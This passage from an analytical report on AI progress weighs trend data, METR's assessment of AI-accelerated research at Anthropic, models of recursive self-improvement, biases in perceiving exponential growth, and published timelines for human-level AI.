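| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 to 169 | 166.6 | 0 to +2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | about 174 | 169.4 | about +5 |

Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September, while Hinchcliffe puts it at about 169 in his November comparison. Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even when the model hasn't. With the lower score, the frontier rose by 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra, the same pace as in the two years before that. The line was therefore a good forecast for nine months after the data in Epoch's analysis end.

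The record-setting models between the break and the end of 2025 all lay within about 2.6 points of the line, but Fable 5.2 lies nearly twice that far above it. The gap equals three and a half months of progress, and using the slower pace of 14 points a year makes it slightly wider.

That is still a single model with an uncertain score. Hinchcliffe notes that its interval overlaps with Astra's, and Epoch's intervals for top models in 2025 were typically five to seven points wide. His chart shows Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend on three measures: the ECI, the Remote Labor Index and RoboDojo, though he describes the distance above the trend as illustrative. RoboDojo is a simulated robotics test on which Anthropic reports 64.9% for Fable 5.2 and 29.8% for Astra. The three results are not fully independent evidence about the pace, because they all come from one unusually good model and Anthropic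 itself reported two of them. Results from a second developer could strengthen the case. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra as the other model at the top of the index.

The next few record scores will show whether there was a one-time jump or the pace has risen. The old trend line reaches about 177 by May 2027. If the best model scores 177 then, Fable 5.2 arrived early and the pace has not changed. If the best model scores 185 or more, the pace has probably risen a second time.

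### The case for a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued in February that METR's data fit a levelling-off about as well as they fit exponential growth. The paper fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises ever faster up to an inflection point, then ever more slowly towards a ceiling. METR had said that such a curve would put the inflection point far in the future, but the paper's fit put it at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

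The fit has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve, but these errors are measured in minutes, so they depend almost entirely on the latest models. A typical error of about five minutes, the square root of 27, is small for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 162 minutes, but as large as GPT-4's whole horizon. METR fitted its curve to logarithms, which count an error by a factor of two equally at every length. A comparison in minutes therefore favours a curve fitted in minutes. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is not fair, and that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it because there were too few models to hold any back.

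They also suggest why growth might look exponential and then stop. In their second model, the horizon is the product of two abilities, one from the basic language model and one from training it to reason, and each follows its own sigmoid. As the first levels off, the second keeps the product climbing. They estimate that the basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. After that, growth fades unless there is another breakthrough. The model tracks METR's exponential forecast until about July 2026 and then falls below it.

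Their stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Still, enough time has passed to check both curves' predictions.

The single sigmoid failed almost at once. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here fell around June 2025. METR's original time-horizon estimates for models from around then were 91 minutes for o3 and 110 for Grok 4, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the dataset, and METR's first estimate for it was above that ceiling, though the estimate's wide confidence interval extended far below it. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16. METR's newer task suite lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 56%, but raising the ceiling by the same factor would bring it to only five or six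 hours.

The two-part model is harder to judge because it was supposed to match the exponential forecast until July 2026. The measurements exceeded both forecasts. Extending GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes at one doubling every seven months gives less than six hours by early July, or about nine hours on the newer suite, but METR had already measured at least 16 hours in May. No plateau has appeared since July. METR's November estimate was still a doubling about every 3.6 months, and Fable 5.2 lies above the ECI line. But four months is a short time, and a levelling-off that begins gradually would be hard to see in so few models.

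Ge and colleagues also prove that if the effects of several technologies multiply together and the technologies level off at regular intervals, total growth continues for a long time but slows as each one levels off. Doubling times should therefore lengthen, yet METR's estimates of them have shortened. A new technology with a larger effect than the previous ones could explain this, although the theorem assumes technologies of equal effect.

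The general warning still holds despite these failures, because the early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential curve. Past growth therefore can't prove that growth will continue. Ge and colleagues and Epoch agree that reasoning models produced the faster pace since 2024, but they disagree about how long one such advance can sustain it. A forecast of a plateau "unless significant breakthroughs happen" is difficult to refute, however, since its defenders can attribute any further growth to a breakthrough. It can be tested only if it includes a ceiling and a date, and the one ceiling implied so far was exceeded less than three months after the paper appeared.

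## Find the cause of a faster pace

How long a faster pace lasts depends on its cause. If a company speeds up by spending more and more on computing, progress slows again when the budget stops growing. If the extra speed comes from AI that helps with AI research, each better model helps build the next, and the speedup might sustain itself, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The scores of released models aren't enough to tell which is happening, because either cause can steepen the trend line. Distinguishing them requires records of what went into the models, which AI companies keep private.

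### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon chart, saw many of these records at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change came from AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

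The team interviewed about 15 key employees. According to the report, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it also saw staff surveys and figures on training compute (the computing used to train models), the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, headcount, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic refused a few requests it considered too sensitive. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

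Anthropic also shared test scores for models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2 (which finished training in July 2026), Model 3 (August–September 2026) and Model 4 (September–October 2026).

METR's main yardstick was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, abstatisticalconsulting explains that it follows Epoch AI's method but adds results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Outsiders therefore cannot recompute it. The evaluations it includes also change. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the same writer reports that Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8 instead of the previous 25, and that the published values of older models shifted slightly.

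### Two estimates that look like one

Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts only for noise in the data under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9.

In the opinion of most of the METR staff on the project, based on all the evidence they saw, by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Thezvi reports those two numbers as a confidence interval, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says the speed-up could be anywhere between them. METR's wording is looser and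 does not exclude values outside that range.

The rise may also be a one-time jump rather than a lasting increase in pace. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year, and a new family of larger models adds a one-time 8 points. The gain that year is 23 points, about 1.5 times the usual, but the next year's gain is 15 again. Anthropic introduced a new family of larger models with Mythos in 2026. Thezvi grants that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

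In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's chart in several ways favours a combination of a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, which fits the data quite well. If that is right, Anthropic did speed up, but part of the 1.9-fold estimate comes from a gain that will not repeat every year. The case against a single jump depends on the newest models, which outsiders cannot test.

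### How METR assigned the cause

Anthropic trains its models with more compute every year, but that alone cannot explain the faster pace. On an index like the AECI, steady exponential growth in compute corresponds to a straight line. Compute could make the line steeper only if its growth sped up, and METR is confident that this was not the cause.

The finding is about training, but Anthropic also needs computing power for experiments and for running the agents that help its researchers. If it speeds up research by running many more agents, the speedup comes from both AI and spending, and it could stall if the company could no longer afford them.

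A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration. Rodriguez reports that METR rejected these as the main cause because they could not explain why the acceleration had lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes adds that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

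The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the added 1.0, and without AI the pace would now be 1.2. Uncertainty about the size of the increase compounds the uncertainty about AI's share. If the pace has risen only 1.3-fold, the same 80% means that AI has raised it from 1.06 to 1.3.

Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. AI had not yet done major work on model training on its own, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR also found no bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms that would stop further progress within 12 months. It held this view tentatively, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

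### What outsiders cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public version largely omits the reasons for the 80% estimate and the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material but could not show it. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

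The chart of AECI scores is public, so other people can test whether Anthropic sped up, but they have much less evidence about why.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for its safety policy on scaling, replied on the same day. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, but "it’s hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

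The cause matters formally to Anthropic because its safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) summarises the two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI rather than to computing or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

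Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not crossed the threshold. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then.

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the amended prospectus, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company said it based this decision "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". On 9 November, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the earlier one covers a single model and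 the later one covers the company's expected progress.

At the end of November, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can verify either measure. The 14-day rule could still produce useful evidence, since a company that does research without its best model for two weeks should notice how much slower the work gets, though two weeks is probably too short to measure the effect on finished models.

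### Did Anthropic just catch up?

A simpler explanation is that Anthropic made the same leap as OpenAI about a year later. The forum writer nostalgebraist argues for this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, using Epoch AI's public index. The frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no similar speedup that year, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025.

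OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore each roughly doubled their pace once. If the two speedups had different causes, and both were available to everyone, the frontier might have doubled its pace twice, to four times the original, but it has not. Nostalgebraist asks why we should attribute Anthropic's doubling to AI research assistants when OpenAI's came before such assistants were very useful. Both doublings could come from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the approaches that score well.

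A lasting faster pace does not by itself point to AI assistance, because OpenAI's switch to reasoning models also produced one. This is a serious objection to the public part of METR's case, in which METR discounts a single breakthrough because the faster pace has lasted. METR also warns that it may have overestimated the acceleration because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

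A rough comparison of slopes suggests that catching up with OpenAI may not explain Anthropic's faster pace. The forum user who redrew the AECI chart gives its recent slope as 29 points a year. If the pace rose 1.9-fold, the slope before the break was about 15 points a year, which is close to the frontier's pace on Epoch's index after the 2024 break. If a point meant the same on both scales, Anthropic would already have been improving as fast as OpenAI, and catching up would be a poor explanation for a further doubling. But the AECI contains different benchmarks and may have a different unit.

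The next few models should help decide between the explanations. If Anthropic merely adopted a better training method late, its line should stay straight at the new slope, as OpenAI's did. If AI research assistance is the main cause and keeps improving, the line should steepen again, and the lines of other companies that use AI heavily in their research should break a second time. METR mentions signs that some growth rates at Anthropic have recently risen further, which would favour AI assistance.

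### Growth that money can buy

Reinforcement learning could also explain a temporary increase in pace. Suppose a company raises reinforcement learning's share of its training compute from 1% to 10% in a year. That tenfold increase adds almost nothing to the total budget. A second one would take up the entire budget, and after that reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total spending.

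*METR Time Horizons*, a response to METR's January 2026 update, used this reasoning to predict that the faster growth of time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning was a sizeable part of compute spending. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues showed no slowdown, but the forecast also covers 2027. METR saw figures for several areas of training at Anthropic, so it could notice such a shift within the total.

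Revenue can sustain the growth of inputs for longer. Better models bring in more money, which pays for more computing, which produces better models. This is also a feedback loop, but it depends on customers and would weaken if they stopped buying. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

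Much of the apparent acceleration in those figures comes from the mix of companies. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. If two companies each earn $1 billion, and one grows 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold, their combined revenue rises from $2 billion to $13.5 billion in the first year, which is 6.75-fold growth, and to $112 billion in the second, which is 8.3-fold. The combined growth rate rises even though each company's rate is constant. Once the faster company makes up nearly all of the total, the combined rate levels off near tenfold, and it stays there only if that company can keep growing that fast.

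### From faster work to faster research

Anthropic staff report much larger gains than METR's twofold estimate. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5.

METR gave these answers limited weight because staff had not thought about them for long. METR (2026) had already criticised the small sample, wording and coarse answer options of an earlier staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had used that survey to argue that its AI could not yet automate research, so METR has distrusted staff surveys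 whether they suggested little progress or a lot.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes similar demands about an earlier claim. A company that publishes such a number should at least include the exact question and how long people spent answering it. "Twelve times as productive" could mean that one task takes a twelfth of the time, that people write 12 times as much code, or that a year's research now takes a month. Counts of code are ambiguous too. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

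Even an accurate figure for one part of the work says little about the whole. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI doubles the speed of 60% of it. If the other 40% is unchanged and everything must happen in sequence, the project takes three weeks plus four, or seven in total. It runs 10 / 7 = 1.43 times as fast. In general,

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (1 − f + f / k)

where f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster that share becomes. With f at 0.6, the whole runs twice as fast only when k reaches 6. At k = 12 the speed-up is 2.2, and even if the work took no time at all, it could not exceed 2.5.

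The calculation is misleading when tasks overlap. If six weeks of programming and four weeks of experiments can start together, the project takes six weeks. Doubling the speed of programming cuts that to four weeks, and further gains in programming speed make no difference because the experiments still take four weeks. If the experiments already take longer than the programming, AI help with the programming doesn't shorten the project.

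It also assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. When programming and analysis take little time, they can check more ideas on paper or at small scale and run only the most promising experiments, which shrinks the slow 40% as well. The same assumption can also overstate the gain, because people who can make charts 12 times as fast may make many that nobody needs and count them as productivity.

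In Cotra's model, by contrast, researchers can partly make up for scarce computing with more labour. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, research output is the square root of labour times computing. With computing fixed, doubling labour multiplies output by about 1.41, almost the same as in the sequential calculation for the 60% example. But twelve times the labour multiplies output by 3.5 in Cotra's model and 2.2 in the sequential one, and only the sequential model limits how far extra labour can raise output. The modest gains of the early years therefore cannot show which model is right, although whether research can keep speeding up depends largely on the answer.

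Cotra then works backwards from METR's estimate. AI progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress and compute is still growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before for total progress to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because AI may not account for all of the acceleration. Squaring that range gives a labour speed-up of about four to nine times.

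She raises this to perhaps ten times because ideas get harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so it needs more and more labour to keep up its new pace. Her result is close to the staff's own figure of 12, but this is only weak confirmation because she chose the assumptions for convenience and considers much higher or lower values plausible.

### The R&D Automation Index

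Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. This measure, the R&D Automation Index, is described in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they might overrate work done by similar models. If they overrate newer models most, as the Center for AI Safety's automated judge did, part of the rise since February comes from newer models producing work that looks more complete than it is. Human researchers could measure the size of the problem by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

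The index cannot be converted directly into a speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, and people did the rest in sequence at their old pace, research would run 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to make the remaining 74% about one and a half times as fast. This is plausible, since employees say that most of the gain comes from assistance, but the index does not measure that part.

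### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The pace of AI progress can double without AI speeding up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a network of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Whether the loops speed up progress, and by how much, depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

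Suppose that 10% better AI raises useful research labour by 10%, and that 10% more labour produces models that are 5% better. The elasticities are 1 and 0.5, and their product is 0.5. An initial improvement of 10% then brings another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of about 20%. The feedback doubles the initial improvement, but progress still depends on new contributions from people and computing. If the product were above 1, each round of improvement would be larger than the last, and progress would sustain itself until something else limited it.

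In this simple picture, a loop with product r multiplies the pace by 1 / (1 − r). METR's central figures, a pace of 1.2 without AI and 2 with it, correspond to an r of 0.4. A threefold acceleration with the same 80% share would raise r only to about 0.53. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with a loop well short of sustaining itself. However, the picture ignores delays and treats r as fixed, although r can rise as better AI takes over more of the research.

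Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation and concluded that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening. Their paper is dated 15 September, seven weeks before METR published its findings. Cotra takes near-term strengthening more seriously. By default, she expects better models to speed up researchers more and more, and she warns that the process could compound very quickly. Her argument holds only if the gains from each new model outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and METR's public evidence does not establish that they will.

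The paper also separates narrow from broad capabilities. AI could get much better at AI research tasks with clear scores, and so speed up its own progress there, without improving as much at other economically valuable work. METR's twofold estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is less certain about messier ones. AI could therefore increasingly speed up its own development at Anthropic while accountants and lawyers see a much smaller change in their work.

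## Allow for how progress feels and how it was forecast

Most people who say that AI is speeding up have never seen METR's evidence from inside Anthropic. They go by how the past year felt, which is weak evidence because steady progress often feels sudden and a real speedup can go unnoticed. Dated forecasts are a better record of what people expected. Some recent ones greatly underestimated the pace of progress, and others overestimated it.

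### Expecting a straight line

People underestimate exponential growth even when they can see the numbers. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), showed people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years and asked them to estimate its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor daily experience with growth processes helped.

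Four decades later, Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff tested a representative sample of Americans on compound growth and paid them for accuracy. They estimated in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016) that about a third ignored compounding altogether. Someone who does this expects $100 at 10% interest to become $300 after 20 years, when it becomes $673. But Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found in 2020, using epidemic scenarios, that people make smaller errors when they hear a doubling time instead of a percentage growth rate.

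In the steady system, task length doubles every six months. Someone who always expects the last gain to repeat will see task length rise from one hour to two, expect three next, and get four. They will then expect six and get eight, then expect 12 and get 16. Their error grows from one hour to two and then four, but the result is always a third higher than they expected. With the accelerating system, which went from one hour to two, eight and 64, the same person would first get 2.7 times what they expected and then 4.6 times. A growing relative error would be a sign of acceleration, but few people write their expectations down, so few can check.

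The same habit can hide acceleration. After several surprises in a row, people may attribute the next one to their usual error, even if progress has sped up.

### The point at which a tool becomes useful

A tool that fails too often is useless, so a smooth rise in reliability can produce an abrupt change in use. An expert who tries the AI first and redoes its failures saves time only if the AI's success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the task takes by hand. If checking takes an hour, the rate must exceed 14% for a seven-hour task and 50% for a two-hour task.

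At the pace calculated earlier for METR's tasks, a gain of 1.9 in log-odds a year, the success rate rises from 45% to 55% in two and a half months. In that time, an analyst with two-hour tasks could go from ignoring the system to using it every day, although it was improving no faster than before. A colleague who needs 80% success would notice nothing for most of another year. Matt Shumer's account of returning to a finished application that needed no corrections fits this pattern. It is good evidence that the models had become reliable enough for his work, but he could not have told from that experience alone whether they had started improving faster.

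Users don't notice acceleration that happens below the threshold. At METR's pace, the success rate takes about 16 months to rise from 5% to 40%. If it took eight, the analyst would still be doing the two-hour tasks by hand at the end and would have no reason to notice the faster pace. Someone whose tasks the system already completes almost every time would have no reason to notice it either.

### Scores without partial credit

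Some tests have a threshold built into the scoring. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller language models and appear in larger ones, often suddenly and without warning from the smaller models' results. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the jump. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two rules that give no credit for a near miss. When the researchers scored arithmetic by how close the answer was to the correct digits, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement.

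The effect is strong on tasks with many steps. If one wrong step ruins a 50-step task, a system that gets 90% of steps right completes the task 0.5% of the time, and one that gets 99% right completes it 60% of the time. The table shows what happens if the error rate per step halves at regular intervals.

| Errors per step | Success on the 50-step task | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
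|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | – | – |
| 5% | 7.7% | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 2.5% | 28.2% | 20.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.25% | 53.3% | 25.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.625% | 73.1% | 19.8 | 0.9 |

This steady improvement seems to speed up and then slow down when measured in percentage points, but seems to slow down the whole time when measured in log-odds. Log-odds therefore don't fully correct misleading scores. On a test made of long chains of steps, log-odds could rise at a constant rate while accuracy per step improved faster and faster.

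Wei replied that for many tasks, only the exact answer matters. A nearly correct sum is of little use, and a client who orders a working program doesn't pay for 49 correct steps out of 50. The jump is real for the user, but Schaeffer and his colleagues are right that it does not show a sudden change in the model. Someone who had measured accuracy step by step could have predicted it.

### More launches, smaller steps

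AI companies now launch models so often that the news alone gives an impression of speed. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship releases by seven companies from March 2023 to July 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Much of the fall comes from new competitors, because eight companies that each launch a model every two months produce about one launch a week between them. Individual companies have sped up too. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's from 103 to 52 to 35. Segreto attributes part of this to companies publishing intermediate versions instead of saving everything for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once. The count omits at least one model, Meta's Muse Spark of April 2026, but one more launch would hardly change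 the averages.

Launch frequency does not measure how much each launch adds, so frequent small releases can make steady progress look fast or disguise a real acceleration. A company that gains 15 points a year on a capabilities index adds 4.8 points per launch if it launches every 116 days, and 1.2 points if it launches every 29. With the shorter interval, its customers get four times as many announcements for the same progress. If each of the more frequent launches added 2.4 points instead, the company would be improving twice as fast as before, but each launch would seem half as impressive as the old ones.

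### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on other questions, gave it 2.3%. Gemini Deep Think did it in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Institute warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

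People who follow the field for a living have also been too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a forecaster who had taken a job at METR revisits predictions for 2026 published on 14 January. A month later, those for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a different kind of error. Its author had expected the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but now puts it at around 20 times and considers more than 100 plausible. The gap between four and 20 is 2.3 doublings, or eight months of progress at METR's November rate. The forecast was wrong about how much existing models could do on one kind of work, not about how fast they were improving. The author also raised the forecast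 for the pace of improvement, reasoning that more useful AI speeds up AI research.

### A scenario that was too fast

The best-known forecast on the other side is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from a small research group called the AI Futures Project. It tells a detailed story in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, with many dated numbers that could later be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the events the scenario places in 2027 would take about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July, with more data, they provisionally raised the figure to 75%, which would put the same events between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. They expected slower growth in computing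 and staff to cause further delays, before counting any help from AI itself.

The 65% is an average of very different things. A critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that it mainly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. The scenario's authors had estimated that uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was only 17% of what they predicted. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction, and a reply on behalf of the scenario's authors says that revenue has since exceeded the prediction.

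Some of the criticism of *AI 2027* also treats its date as a firmer forecast than it was. According to a note that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues added in November 2025, 2027 was their most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. Suppose someone gives the event a 5% chance in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total first passes 50% in 2030. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview, Eli Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing but had become an early date by the time they published.

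The group has since changed its dates several times and used different milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A higher milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers without any AI.

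| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario's rise to superintelligence | 2027 most likely, medians somewhat later |
| January 2026 | AI that can program autonomously | Early 2030s |
| January 2026 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
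| 10 November 2026 | SAR | All the authors consider 2027 likely |

The January dates come from the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* and the April ones from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the AI Futures Project wrote that its dates had moved only slightly earlier, so the large change came in the autumn.

Critics took the move to later dates as evidence that the original forecast was wrong. In November 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that human-level AI was not coming in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In April 2026, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* reported the authors' new range as 2029 to 2032. Seven months later, they were back at 2027. The revisions show how much the forecasts depend on the latest evidence, but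 they cannot show which forecast is right because none of these dates has arrived.

### Current dates and what they refer to

Forecasts of "human-level" or "general" AI range from 2027 to the next century, partly because they describe different things.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. The date usually quoted, 2050, is the median assuming this happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only about 40%, half of 80%, so the unconditional median must be later.

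In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about when machines could automate human work. Those asked about tasks gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Those asked about occupations gave a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify and suggests that the answers partly reflect the wording. In a survey a year earlier, the forecast for tasks was 2060 rather than 2047.

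Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two questions about general AI. The question about "weakly general AI" requires one system to pass four tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. The stricter question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so a lack of progress in robotics could delay the answer even if AI did all office work.

| Forecast | Made in | What has to exist | Date |
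|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, tasks | Late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, occupations | Late 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |
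| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | One system passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | July 2026 | Harder tests, including robotic assembly | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the last two forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. The SAR forecast covers only AI research and assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down by much, so a long industry-wide pause would leave it untested. The last forecast matters most for knowledge workers, but it was soon reported without its definition. Jauns.lv's *2027 год может стать поворотным моментом на рынке труда*, a Russian-language article from Latvia that cites Forbes, gives the same 35–65% for AI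 that can automate most office tasks. That is much easier to achieve, so the group would presumably have given it a higher probability.

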